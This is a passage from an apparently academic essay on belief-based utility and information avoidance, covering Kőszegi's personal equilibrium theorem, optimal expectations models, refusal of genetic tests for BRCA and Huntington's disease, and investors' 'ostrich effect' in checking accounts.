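Suppose a familiar resort is worth 10 to a traveller. A place she has never seen is equally likely to be worth 16 or 6, so it is worth 11 on average, but the uncertainty would cause her months of worry beforehand, which is as bad as losing 2. In the spring she prefers the resort, because the worry reduces the value of the new place to 9. By the day of departure the worrying is over, and she prefers the new place. If she foresees in the spring that she will change her mind, she worries anyway and ends up with 9 instead of 10. She would therefore pay up to 1 for a booking at the resort that she could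 not cancel.

This traveller is dynamically inconsistent, but she likes information. Even if she had to go to the new place, she would want to hear in the spring what it was like, because knowing would spare her the worry and be worth 2. The patient is consistent and dislikes information, so neither inconsistency nor information aversion implies the other.

The traveller disagrees with her later self because her worry depends on the spread of possible outcomes, while her later self cares only about their average. The patient has no such conflict, because her feelings depend only on her expected health, which her later self also wants to maximize. If she instead dreaded the worst possible outcome, she might plan on a cautious operation and then choose a riskier one on the day.

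Caplin and Leahy thought the traveller's situation was the normal one. They considered time consistency an unnatural assumption for emotions of this kind, and noted that the Kreps–Porteus model is the special case of theirs in which the agent is consistent. If they are right, the patient's consistency is possible but atypical, and we should expect many anxious people to have both problems. Whether they are right depends on how people feel, which we can't determine from the logic of belief-based utility.

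Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, gives a purer example, in which a diner has the same utility function before and during dinner. She would like to look forward to a light meal, but at dinner she would rather eat a rich one, whatever she had expected.

| | Eats a light meal | Eats a rich meal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a light meal | 2 | 3 |
| Expected a rich meal | 0 | 1 |

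She gets 2 from expecting the light meal and 1 from eating the rich one. She would most like to expect the light meal and then eat the rich one, which would give her 3, but she correctly predicts what she will choose. At the table her expectation is already fixed, so the rich meal gives her 1 more than the light meal, whichever she expected. She therefore expects the rich meal, eats it and gets 1, although expecting and eating the light meal would have given her 2.

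One can still say that the traveller's two selves want different things, but the diner's two selves agree about the value of every cell in the table. They differ in timing, since only the earlier self can still affect what she expects.

### Personal equilibrium and Kőszegi's theorem

The diner cannot first choose her expectations and then decide what to eat, because each has to fit the other. Kőszegi calls this fit a personal equilibrium. In the first period of his two-period model, the person learns what options she will have later and forms an expectation about what she will choose. In the second period, she chooses with that expectation fixed. In a personal equilibrium, each self does the best it can at the time, and the person does what she expected to do. If the outcome involves chance, she expects the correct probabilities.

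Some situations have more than one equilibrium. Suppose a person who expects to exercise gets a utility of 3 from exercising and 2 from staying on the sofa. If she instead expects to stay on the sofa, she feels so listless that she gets 0 from exercising and 1 from the sofa. In both cases, she does what she expects to do. Exercising is the better equilibrium, but she cannot always make herself expect it, and Kőszegi does not assume that she can.

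Such cases expose problems with two common definitions of time consistency. The first requires a person's earlier and later selves to have the same preferences. The diner meets this definition, although she cannot carry out her best plan. The second requires that a person never gain from binding her later choice. Someone who stays on the sofa would gain from a binding promise to exercise, but only because the promise would change her expectations. If she had expected to exercise, she would have done so willingly.

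A person is consistent by Kőszegi's own definition if, whenever her later self would rather depart from what she expected, her earlier self would also have preferred to expect and carry out the new choice. The diner is inconsistent because, after expecting the light meal, she would rather eat the rich one, but she would not have wanted to expect it. The patient is consistent because any treatment her later self prefers has a higher expected health, so it would also have been better to look forward to.

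His main theorem says when utility from anticipation makes no difference to behaviour. Suppose that a person

- is consistent in this sense,
- is neutral to information, so that she does not care whether she hears useless news early or late, and
- is free of self-fulfilling expectations that leave one equilibrium better than another for her later self.

Under the weak technical assumption that some outcome could always make her later self better off, she chooses exactly like someone with no feelings about the future. In every decision, she maximizes the expected value of the same utility function, which depends only on physical outcomes.

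The proof starts with consistency, which guarantees that the earlier self's favourite feasible plan is an equilibrium. If the later self wanted to depart from it, the earlier self would have preferred the departure too. There may be other equilibria, but with no self-fulfilling expectations the later self is indifferent between them, and by consistency so is the earlier self. The person therefore always does what her earlier self thinks best. Neutrality to information then implies that her utility depends only on what happens, and not also on what she expected. This is because she would do equally well if she always learned the outcome in advance, and in that case her expectation and the outcome are the same.

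The theorem fails if any condition is dropped, so information aversion is a departure in its own right. The patient violates only neutrality to information, and the diner violates only consistency. The diner is neutral to information because her enjoyment of expecting a light meal is proportional to the meal's probability, so early news would neither help nor hurt her on average. Kőszegi also proves that a consistent person whose later utility adds feelings to outcomes must behave as Kreps and Porteus described, which supports Caplin and Leahy's remark.

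Neutrality can fail even for someone who does not mind living with uncertainty. Suppose an employee hears that she will get a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000. If she does not find out which now, she will later be either disappointed or pleasantly surprised. If disappointment hurts more than surprise pleases, she wants to know now. In a related example of Kőszegi's, a job seeker has an equal chance of getting a great job, a mediocre one or a bad one. Hearing nothing leaves her 3 units of utility worse off than hearing the full news. Hearing only whether she got the mediocre job leaves her 4 units worse off, because two times in three she is left hoping for the great job and fearing the bad one. She therefore prefers full news to none, but prefers no news to this partial news.

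### Does Good's theorem fail, or does it not apply?

Good's proof assumes that an agent who receives the signal can still do anything it could have done without it. After a test, the patient can still choose the same treatment, but she can no longer spend the year of waiting without knowing the result. If the outcome includes that year, the test removes an option as well as adding some. The theorem then does not apply to her, so her refusal is not a counterexample.

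Philosophers have long argued about this kind of defence because it seems to work too easily. John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem circular, which decision theory forbids. The circle disappears if staying at home after turning down a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines this defence and Broome's worry that if any difference can create a new outcome, no pattern of choice could break the rules of decision theory.

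Broome's own remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Belief-based utility passes this test more easily than most cases. A year of dread and a calm year are different experiences, and the reason to prefer the calm one is obvious without a theory of rationality. Maurice's cowardice is a more doubtful case because it consists only in what he turned down.

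The economist Mark Machina discussed a related problem in 1989. A mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. The girl wins the toss, and the boy asks for another. If the mother cared only about who got the treat, she would have to agree, since she would still prefer a toss to handing it over, and she would go on tossing forever. She refuses because the boy has already had his chance. One way to describe this is to count the fair toss as part of the outcome. Machina preferred to leave the outcomes unchanged and let the mother's present preferences depend on the risks the children have already run. The patient can keep to her plan without either approach, because once she has a belief about her condition, how she came to hold it does not affect which treatment she prefers.

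Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss redescription as a defence of expected utility against the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, two patterns of choice that seem reasonable but violate the theory. In the Allais case, defenders usually redescribe winning nothing as worse for someone who gave up a guaranteed prize, because she will regret it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes Mongin and Baccelli's verdict that modelling regret this way would be "utterly unpractical". He allows that they may be right for some applications, but would still try to keep the simple expected-utility rule and put the restrictions on the utility function. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the same defence in three major cases, including counterexamples from the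 economist Amartya Sen.

The patient's model already has the restrictions that Schwarz asks for. It adds only her posterior to the outcome, and it still rules out a good deal. Eliaz and Spiegler proved that it cannot represent a patient who wants full information only when she is optimistic, and under Kőszegi's conditions she will almost always accept news that is small enough. Later models that add her previous beliefs or her attention rule out less, so Broome's worry applies more strongly to them. Kőszegi argued in his health paper that the standard model is the one in error, because it assumes that people care only about physical payoffs and so misdescribes what they are choosing between.

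In one case, the redescription makes no difference to behavior. Kőszegi compares a person who cares only about tomorrow's outcome with one who cares only about her expectation today of that outcome. If the second person's utility is the average outcome she expects, the two make the same choices in every decision problem, because a rational person's expectations are correct on average. To tell them apart, Kőszegi suggests asking a representative who knows the person's wishes and chooses for her. The representative could decide whether she should expect a good outcome and then get a bad one, a choice nobody with accurate expectations can make for herself. The patient can be distinguished without a representative because she is willing to give up health to avoid useless news.

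### Whether others can exploit her

Decision theorists often defend their axioms by showing that someone who violates them will accept a series of trades that leaves her certainly worse off. The man at the dinner can be led into such trades if he does not foresee his own behaviour. Suppose he knows the harm is 21. Today he pays a friend to lock up the wine. At the table, where drinking seems worth 1.5 to him, he pays the friend again to unlock it, and then he drinks it. The patient would not pay to commit to a treatment or to undo that commitment, because she never wants to reverse her choice.

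If only health counts, she loses the five points that the test would have gained her. Trimmer and colleagues note that natural selection acts on what animals do, regardless of how they feel about it, so by that standard her feelings are a handicap. But she knowingly gives up the five points, which is different from being led through trades that she would reject if she saw them together.

Threats are a greater danger to her, because someone who holds her test result can demand payment for not telling her. In the original problem, she would give up as much as 2.6 points of health to avoid hearing it. This threat would not work on an agent with standard utility, which would welcome the free information. The man at the dinner is also vulnerable before he learns the harm, but only while he cannot bind himself.

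Giving in to a threat is not in itself irrational, since a shopkeeper with ordinary preferences might pay someone not to break his windows. But a blackmailer who threatens to reveal news still has the news after the agent meets his demand. He can take the 2.6 points and come back the next day, when she would give up as much as 3.1 more, since she now expects worse health and fears bad news more. If she foresees this, she will refuse the first demand unless she has some assurance that it is the last. She can also end the blackmail at any time by letting him tell her, so with foresight she never agrees to lose more than 2.6 points in total.

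A blackmailer who has read the result and makes threats only when it is bad also reveals it by making the threat, so a Bayesian patient has no reason left to pay. The blackmailer can extract money only if he would have made the same threat after a good result, or if he does not know the result because the envelope is still sealed.

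## Genetic testing and the choice not to know, 1993 to 2026

A genetic test comes close to the free signal in these models. It needs one blood sample, it often costs the patient little or nothing, and for a few diseases the result is almost conclusive. Since the 1990s researchers have counted how many people want the result, and one study spent about ten years following people who had not taken the test.

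### Cancer genes

People who inherit a harmful mutation in the gene BRCA1 have a much higher risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In a study published in 1996, the psychologist Caryn Lerman and colleagues offered test results, after a counselling session, to adults from families with such a mutation. Of the 279 people in the study, 192 completed a first interview. The people who asked for their result made up 60 percent of those interviewed and 43 percent of the whole group. The refusal rate was therefore 40 percent, or 57 percent if people who did not complete the interview count as refusing.

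In a second study by Lerman's group, from 1998, many subjects turned down test results that could have helped them choose preventive measures. Later papers report different refusal rates. Barigozzi and Levaggi write that 46 percent of subjects refused to hear the result after a laboratory had tested their blood. Another paper gives 169 of 396 people, or about 43 percent.

In the 1996 study, people with more affected relatives and people who knew more about the test were more likely to ask for their result. The odds of asking were almost four times as high for people with health insurance as for those without it. Dread alone would not obviously explain the insurance difference. A result is worth less to someone who can't pay for the screening or surgery that should follow it.

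### Ten years of Huntington's disease

Less can be done about Huntington's disease, the disorder in Schweizer and Szech's example, but the test for it, which dates from 1993, is more accurate. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data from a study that ran from 1999 to 2010, covering 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and had not taken the test when they enrolled. Roughly every nine months, participants estimated their chance of carrying the mutation that causes the disease. An investigator who did not know their genetic status then examined them for signs of the disease and did not share the findings with them.

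About 7 percent took the test over the ten years, and about 5 percent did so before they had any signs. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and the total was perhaps twice that with the consultations that most centres require.

Testing became more common as signs appeared, and it was most common among people whose signs were almost conclusive. The chance of carrying the mutation falls to about 4 percent for people who reach their late fifties without signs, but they were no more likely to get tested than people in their twenties.

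People who stayed untested underestimated their risk. Those with few signs put it at about 40 percent on average, when the true figure was about 50 percent. As the true risk approached 100 percent, the average estimate rose only to just over 50 percent. Among untested people whose signs left the investigator more than 99 percent confident that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent said there was no chance they carried the mutation.

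Their lives also looked like those of people without the mutation. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each group was to report an event in the past year than people who had tested negative, adjusted for age, sex and education.

| | Divorce | Retirement | Major financial change | Change in recreation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, no signs | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −4.8 |
| Untested, strong signs (risk above 90%) | +0.7 | +3.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
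| Certain they carry the mutation | +4.3 | +5.8 | +15.8 | +11.7 |

If people acted on their true risk, the second row should be close to the third. Some of the individual estimates are imprecise. The standard error for financial changes in the second row, for example, is almost 6 points. Strong signs also do seem to affect retirement. Averaged over all the events, including pregnancy, the difference was 1.9 points for untested people with strong signs and 10.2 points for people who were certain.

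### Choosing what to believe

Oster and colleagues explain these findings with the optimal expectations model that Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published in 2005. A person in that model chooses her beliefs, then acts on them as if they were true. More optimistic beliefs make the wait more pleasant but lead to worse decisions. A little optimism usually leaves her better off, because slightly wrong beliefs lead to only slightly wrong decisions, which do almost no harm. The choice doesn't have to be conscious, and Oster and colleagues suggest that people may make it by ignoring signs that contradict what they want to believe.

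In their version, a person carries the mutation with probability p and picks one of two life plans. Her later utility depends on the plan and on whether she carries the mutation.

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for health | 1 | −Ω |
| Plans for illness | 1 − Φ | 0 |

The wrong plan costs Φ if she is healthy and Ω if she is ill. While she waits, she also enjoys δ times the utility she expects. If she has not taken the test, she can believe that her risk is any number π, but she must then follow the plan that is best according to π. She chooses π to maximize

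δ · E[u | π] + E[u | p]

The first term is her anticipation, which depends on what she believes. The second is the average outcome, which depends on the true risk. If she takes the test, she learns the truth and can no longer believe anything else.

Up to a cutoff p\*, her best choice is to believe that she is certainly healthy and plan for health. This gives her δ while she waits and (1 − p) − pΩ later. The test would give her (1 + δ)(1 − p) − C, where C is its cost. The value of the test is the difference between the two:

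p(Ω − δ) − C

With probability 1 − p she is healthy. She pays for the test but nothing else changes, because she already believed she was healthy and had planned for it. With probability p she is ill. The test then lets her avoid a loss of Ω by correcting her plan, but she loses δ because she can no longer look forward to good health.

Suppose p is 0.5, Ω and Φ are both 0.4, and the test is free. When the two costs are equal, the cutoff is 0.5 + δ(1 + Φ)/(4Φ), so a risk of 0.5 is always below it. The next table compares this person with a Bayesian who has the same utility function but must believe the true risk.

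| | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the test | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Untested, chooses her belief | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Untested, Bayesian | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Value of the test if she can choose her belief | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Value of the test to the Bayesian | +0.26 | +0.30 |

The Bayesian wants the test in both cases. Her expected utility is 0.3 under either plan without the test and 0.5 with it. She counts this utility once when it arrives and again, with weight δ, while she waits. For a fixed plan, her anticipation is linear in her belief, so the argument behind Good's theorem applies. Stronger anticipation makes her want the test more, because she also looks forward to the benefit of having the right plan.

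The other person refuses the test at δ = 0.5 although her utility is nowhere concave in her beliefs. She refuses because the test would take away her freedom to believe she is healthy. The patient in Kőszegi's model has no such freedom and avoids finding out because bad news hurts more than good news helps. Eliaz and Spiegler proved their negative results only for agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so those results do not apply to optimal expectations.

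### How well the model fits

For someone with δ below Ω, the value of the test rises with risk up to the cutoff, so a small cost can deter people at moderate risk but not those with signs. With δ = 0.3 and C = 0.06, for instance, such a person takes the test only once their risk passes 60 percent. This matches the rise in testing as signs appeared and the lack of interest among older people without signs.

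Concave utility fits this pattern less well. For the patient with square-root utility whose health will be 100 or 20 whatever she does, a perfect test lowers expected utility by 0.51 units at a risk of 50 percent, 0.27 at 90 percent and 0.14 at 10 percent. The loss shrinks as she approaches certainty in either direction and is smallest when she is probably healthy, but in the study only the people who were moving towards bad news became more willing to test. This comparison is not decisive, because a test also has less practical value to someone who is already nearly sure. The stated beliefs are stronger evidence, since Bayesians with accurate priors would not hold them on average, however much they disliked news.

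The optimal expectations model does not fit all of the data either. In the simple version, people below the cutoff should say that their risk is zero, but the average answer was about 40 percent. The value of the test should fall as risk rises above the cutoff. With δ = 0.3 in the example, the cutoff is 76 percent, and the test is worth nothing once the risk reaches 87 percent. Oster and colleagues use illustrative numbers that put the cutoff at 92 percent, but testing was highest among people whose risk was above 99 percent.

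Some of those people may have wanted proof instead of information. In a separate dataset, 75 percent of people who noticed symptoms before any testing later took a test, perhaps to support a disability claim. Oster and colleagues include such a benefit in their model. Someone who is sure she has the disease has no comforting belief left to lose, so she may want a test she refused for years.

In *Anticipation of Deteriorating Health and Information Avoidance*, Schünemann, Strulik and Trimborn (2020) point out that Oster and colleagues could set δ as high as they needed to explain refusal. In their own model, people also choose their beliefs, but the parameters come from data on ageing and health spending. The model predicts that a 20-year-old at risk of Huntington's disease would pay about $130,000, or five years' wages, to avoid the test. Nobody has observed such a payment, but the prediction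 does show that a motive of this type could easily outweigh a fee of a few hundred dollars.

### Is this person rational?

Oster and colleagues say that people who avoid testing in their model are not making a mistake, and they warn against revealing genetic results by accident. Oster told CNN (2016) that "it may be optimal to choose overly optimistic beliefs". This is right by the model's own standard, because the person gets the highest total utility she can, with later outcomes weighted by their true probabilities. But she does so by believing something her evidence does not support. A Bayesian with her utility function would accept the test, whereas the patient in Kőszegi's model can refuse one and still be a perfect Bayesian.

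She may also be dynamically inconsistent. Suppose her risk is 80 percent, δ is 0.5, and the other numbers stay the same. Taking the test would give her 0.30. If she skips it, believes she is healthy and plans for health, she gets 0.38. She would get 0.42 if she could commit to planning for illness while still believing she was healthy. She cannot do this without help, because once she believes she is healthy, planning for illness looks like a waste of 0.4. She would therefore pay to have someone else set her plan in advance, which Kőszegi's patient would never do.

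At a risk of 50 percent she has no use for such an arrangement. If she believes she is healthy, planning for health gives her 0.80 and planning for illness would give her 0.60, so she later makes the choice she would have wanted. Her change of belief can still cost her money. Before she settles on a belief, a trader could sell her a policy that pays out if she becomes ill, at a price that reflects the true risk. Once she is sure that she is healthy, he could buy it back for almost nothing. She can avoid the loss only if she foresees the second trade and refuses the first.

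### Other reasons to refuse

Money and time seem to matter little. Among participants in the Huntington study who had not taken the test, 20 percent said the financial cost was an important reason and 8 percent said the time it took was, while 60 percent said they preferred living with uncertainty. Oster and colleagues also cite a study in Malawi by Rebecca Thornton, in which about 20 percent of people did not collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to collect them.

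Fear of losing insurance is a more serious rival explanation. Many Americans paid for the Huntington test themselves, probably to keep the result private. Canadians had less to fear because they have national health insurance, but only about 7 percent of those at risk took a predictive test, compared with 5 percent in the United States, though the two countries may differ in other ways. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 has since prohibited genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment (*An Exploratory Ethnographic Study of Issues and Concerns with Whole Genome Sequencing*, 2013). It does not cover long-term care insurance, which matters a great deal to someone who may need full-time care in middle age. According to Medical Xpress' *Why adults at risk for Huntington's choose not to learn* (2019), as many as 90 percent of people with an affected parent still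 chose not to take the test.

The lack of a cure for Huntington disease makes a test result less useful, which helps explain why so few people want one. Oster and colleagues report testing rates of about 60 percent for breast and ovarian cancer genes and 40 percent for colon cancer genes in families with a history of the disease. But even a less useful result has some value to an agent with standard utility. People who knew they carried the Huntington mutation retired earlier and rearranged their finances, so the information evidently affected their decisions.

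Standard utility could explain why untested people lived as if they were healthy if wrongly planning for illness was much worse than wrongly planning for health. For someone with a 90 percent risk to plan for health, it would have to be at least nine times as bad. Oster and colleagues asked 300 people online whether they would rather have children too early or too late, and asked the same about retirement. The answers split almost evenly, which gives no sign that one mistake is much worse than the other. But the respondents were not at risk of Huntington's disease, and they were asked only which mistake they would prefer, not how much worse the other would be.

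The most specific objection comes from neurology. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* that the disease damages brain regions people need to notice their own impairments. Patients overrate their own abilities but rate other people's accurately. In one study of people who already knew they carried the mutation, half of those who developed visible signs were unaware of them at first. These people had their test results, so they were not avoiding the news. Impaired awareness would also explain why the share of people who said they had no risk at all was highest among those with the most visible signs. The optimal expectations model cannot explain this, because it implies that the share should never rise with risk.

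This undermines the most striking evidence for chosen beliefs, which comes from people who were already ill. It explains much less well why people without signs refuse the test, since many of them do not have the mutation and have healthy brains. Oster and colleagues also report optimism in people with fairly mild signs. But Klinowski and Paulsen cite evidence that people can begin to lose awareness years before a diagnosis, so this optimism could also have a neurological cause.

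Similar behaviour among people at risk of other diseases would count against a purely neurological explanation. After a positive BRCA test, women have more cancer screening and are more likely to have their ovaries removed. Untested women from affected families behave like women with a negative result. People who test positive for HIV take fewer sexual risks afterwards, while those who test negative don't change their behaviour. Oster and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive, partly because treatment changes the value of a result.

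The Huntington study excluded anyone who had taken the test before enrolling, so it missed people who wanted to learn their status when they were young. However, testing was about as rare in the study as among people at risk generally, and the results were almost the same for participants who enrolled before the age of 45. A harder problem is that people who choose to learn their status may differ from people who do not, so some of the difference in how they live may have existed before the test.

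### Who takes tests now

Recent figures for cancer genes depend heavily on the stage at which researchers start counting people. *Psychosocial impact of breast/ovarian (BRCA1/2) cancer-predictive genetic testing* followed people who came to nine British genetics clinics between 1996 and 2000. It obtained questionnaires from 298 people, and only six others declined the test after counselling. Most people who did not want to know probably never came to a clinic.

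*Community-Based Hereditary Breast and Ovarian Cancer Family History Assessment and Genetic Testing* reports a survey of 1,286 Spanish-speaking women in California. The programme offered free tests and counselling to the 111 at high risk, 18 of whom had already had a test. Of the other 93, 33 took one, 37 declined, and the programme lost touch with 23. Only about a third used the test, even though it was free and someone helped with the kit. These numbers do not separate fear of the result from distrust, inconvenience or lack of interest.

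People may find a less definite result easier to accept. The ASCO Post reports that 165 of 208 women agreed to receive a polygenic risk score for breast cancer, which combines many small genetic effects and leaves the outcome uncertain. This fits the idea that people prefer vague tests, but the women had not chosen between a vague test and a precise one. Oster and colleagues mention a similar possibility when people choose their beliefs, since an inaccurate test leaves some room for optimism.

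NHGRI's *NIH researchers find many people want secondary genomic findings after initially refusing* reports that about half of the people who had declined to learn their genetic risks for treatable or preventable diseases changed their minds after a healthcare provider gave them more detail. They may have misunderstood what they were first offered, or the detail may have shown them how much they could do with the result.

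The optimal expectations model implies that a treatment could sharply change demand for testing. For the person with a 50 percent risk and δ = 0.5, the test was worth −0.05. Suppose a new treatment raises the value of being ill with the right plan from 0 to 0.2, but only for people who start it before they have symptoms. Taking the test is now worth 0.90 to her and going without it is still worth 0.80, so she takes the test. The higher testing rates for treatable cancers are consistent with this prediction, although those diseases differ from Huntington's in many other ways.

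In Schünemann and colleagues' model, a woman on an average wage takes the BRCA test and gets treatment if she needs it. A woman below a certain wage declines the test even if it is free, because treatment would cost her too much and the test would only give her something to dread. This may be why people with health insurance were much more likely to ask for their results in Lerman's 1996 study.

### Life after the result

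If people refuse tests because they expect dread, those who receive bad results should feel worse. For cancer genes, researchers have mostly found little lasting harm. In the 1996 study, people without the mutation had fewer symptoms of depression one month after their results than before, and people with it had no more. According to CancerNetwork, Lerman later told a conference that depression scores did not change significantly over six months among carriers, non-carriers or the 90 people who had declined. AJMC reports that in a more recent study of tests for several cancer genes, the average distress score was 2 out of 30 after three months. But only 11 percent of those people had a harmful mutation, so the average is weak evidence of how people react to bad results.

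People who choose to be tested also expect to cope with the result. Susan Domchek, the senior author of another study that found no significant rise in anxiety or depression, warned in a Penn Medicine statement that people who expected to become anxious had "excluded themselves from the testing altogether". *An Exploratory Ethnographic Study* describes 25 people who unexpectedly learned that they carried a mutation. None reported extreme anxiety, and four had moderate anxiety that passed. However, Schünemann and colleagues cite work on other diseases in which a diagnosis of HIV or prostate cancer lowered people's quality of life.

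The cancer-gene findings can be read in two ways. People who refuse may be right that they would suffer more than those who accept. Or they may overestimate how bad they would feel and for how long, in which case refusing is a mistake even by the standard of belief-based utility. To tell these apart, researchers would have to know how people who refused would have felt after hearing their test results, but they cannot ethically force anyone to hear them.

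### Avoidance across diseases

In 2025, Konstantin Offer and colleagues published the broadest count so far of people who avoid medical information. They combined 92 studies with 564,497 participants in 25 countries and found that about one person in three does so, according to the Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health*. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's release of the same title says this includes avoiding doctor's appointments and educational material as well as tests. Because the information in many of these cases takes time and effort to get, the figure is not an estimate of how many people would refuse a free and accurate result.

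The Laconia Daily Sun lists cognitive overload first among the strongest predictors, followed by low confidence in managing healthcare decisions, fear of stigma and distrust of the medical system. None of these is a measure of dread. Some are costs that Good's theorem excludes by assuming that information is free. Someone who distrusts doctors may also think the information is worth little, and someone who fears stigma may worry about what others will learn from the result. Overload is harder to classify, because it can mean that a diagnosis is difficult to understand or painful to think about.

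Li's earlier meta-analysis, *Information avoidance in the age of COVID-19* (2023), combined 17 studies of the pandemic and also looked at cognitive, emotional and social causes together. Most of its samples were not representative. Offer and colleagues found that avoidance varied between world regions, which suggests that healthcare systems affect it. According to Gizmodo, they did not examine whether avoiding information harmed people's health.

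## Investors and laboratory subjects, 2009 to 2026

Checking an investment account online is quick and usually free, and the website records every visit. Researchers can therefore use logins to see when people want to know how their money is doing, without the complications that doctors and insurers add to the evidence on genetic tests. In the laboratory, researchers can also offer information that can't help with any decision, so nobody wants it for that reason.

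### Fewer logins after the market falls

*The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) studies investors who hear how the stock market has done and then decide whether to check their own accounts. The name comes from Galai and Sade, who had used it for investors who pretend that risky situations do not exist.

In their model, looking does two things. It makes the investor feel her return more strongly, by a factor of 1 + α, and it makes her get used to her new balance at once. If she waits, she feels the return less strongly now, but a fraction θ of it still feels new when she finally sees the figures. If her utility is linear and the market news leads her to expect a return of p, looking now is better than waiting by

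(α − θ)p

Suppose that α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2.

| | Looks now | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Market news suggests a gain of 2% | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Market news suggests a loss of 2% | −3.0 | −2.4 |

She looks at her account after the gain and waits after the loss. Her own return may differ from the market's, but the difference averages zero, so with linear utility it doesn't affect her choice. She waits because looking would make a loss she already expects hurt more, and she would wait even if she already knew her exact return. If θ were larger than α, she would look only after losses.

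Karlsson and his co-authors tested this on two sets of records. Between January 2002 and October 2004, about 9,800 people a day logged in to the Swedish state pension system without changing their investments. When the Swedish stock index was 1 percent higher relative to its average over the previous four days, 120 to 140 more people did so, an increase of just over 1 percent. At Vanguard, a large American investment company, the same rise in the US index brought 18,000 to 23,000 more logins a day between 2006 and mid-2008, or about 4 to 6 percent of the average.

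In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) recorded every login in 2007 and 2008 to 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts, chosen at random from those whose owners received no paper statements. Total logins were 9.5 percent lower on the day after the Dow Jones index fell, and were also lower when investors expected prices to be more volatile.

### Reasons other than dread

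Sicherman and colleagues found that investors logged in about 8 percent less after a bad day in the market, even after allowing for news coverage, expected volatility and returns over the previous month. News coverage could explain some of a drop in logins if newspapers write less about a falling market. The study measured coverage by counting front-page articles about the stock market in two national newspapers, and each extra article went with about 4 percent more logins.

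Ordinary inattention can explain why many people rarely log in, but it would make logins depend on the market's direction only if looking were more useful after a rise. The trading records show little sign that it was. The median investor logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on one. Investors who logged in after a fall were about 13 percent more likely to trade than those who logged in on other days, so falls seem to have given people more to do. But investors who intend to trade have to log in however bad the news is, which weakens this evidence.

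An investor might also avoid logging in because she expects to panic and sell, just as the man at the dinner refused a test that would have led him to drink. The investors whose logins dropped most clearly after market falls also traded less in falling markets, and Sicherman and his co-authors suggest that this may have saved some of them from mistakes. Weekend logins help separate this motive from dread. Markets are closed, so a second login on Sunday reveals nothing new and investors cannot trade on it immediately. Yet more people logged in on both days after the market had risen during the week.

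Investors who held only bonds provide another check, since a fall in the stock market was not bad news for their savings. Among the 1,707 of them whose logins clearly depended on the market, two-thirds logged in more after it fell. Bond prices often rose when stocks fell, and some bondholders may have enjoyed comparing themselves with people who owned stocks.

The pattern did not hold after daily falls of more than about 3 percent, most of them in late 2008. Investors logged in more after these falls than after a day with no change. In the linear version of the model, a larger fall should make them less likely to log in. Either checking their accounts becomes much more useful in a crash, or people become too curious to stay away.

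Investors did not all avoid their accounts after bad days. Logins fell for 54 percent of the accounts and rose for 43 percent, while the rest had no logins at all. Most of these individual estimates are too imprecise to mean much. Of the 13,862 accounts with a statistically significant pattern, 10,962 (79 percent) were checked less after falls and 2,900 (21 percent) were checked more. If nobody had responded to the market, chance alone would have produced about 2,400 significant results in each direction, which is not far below the number checked more but well below the number checked less.

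These results are a problem for the form of Kreps and Porteus's model that economists use most. As Sicherman and colleagues point out, its parameters make an investor either always or never prefer early news, whatever the market has just done. The general model is more flexible, because Φ could be concave when her prospects are poor and convex when they are good.

People also avoid checking their bank balances. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel found from bank login records that people checked more often when they held more cash than usual or had just received income. They checked less often once their balance became negative, and even less as the overdraft grew. An overdrawn customer may face penalties that a transfer would prevent, so someone who cared only about money would probably have more reason to check.

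### Looking again at known gains

In most models of belief-based utility, an investor who already knows her return has no reason to seek out or avoid looking at it. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, argue that investors respond to known returns anyway. Their sample contained about 69,000 accounts at Barclays, a British bank, from 2012 to 2016. They studied the five trading days after an investor bought a stock, in cases where the investor made no further trades during those days.

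Investors logged in on about 45 percent of days after the new stock had lost value or stayed level, and 3.7 percentage points more often after it had gained. Adjusting for the size of the gain or loss, the market and the investor's other stocks reduced the difference to 1.5 points. If investors had been logging in to find out how the stock had done, they would not yet have known about its gains and could not have logged in more often after them.

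Investors may still have known only roughly how their stocks had done, for example that the price was up but not by how much. The experiments by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues deal with this better. In the main one, the researchers emailed 1,780 British investors a full account of how their most valuable stock had performed over six months, then offered each of them £1 to answer a survey about it. The analysis left out 27 people who had misunderstood the email. Among the rest, 25.7 percent of those whose stock had fallen answered the survey. The rate was 5.1 percentage points higher among those whose stock had risen, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or close to 10 points.

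The investors had chosen their own stocks, so which of them held winners was only loosely random, and people who pick winners may also be more willing to take surveys. But two further experiments supported the same interpretation. Doubling the payment raised participation by less than having a winning stock did. Promising new information about the stock in return for completing the survey made little difference to participation.

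An investor who turns down £1 to avoid thinking about a known loss would hold the same beliefs if she took the money. Her choice therefore can't be explained by utility that depends only on the posterior, or by Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. Golman and Loewenstein's framework can explain it, because it assumes that a belief matters more when a person attends to it. This also suggests a second reading of the earlier login data. Some of the investors who didn't log in after a fall probably feared what they would learn, but others may have known it already and preferred not to look at it.

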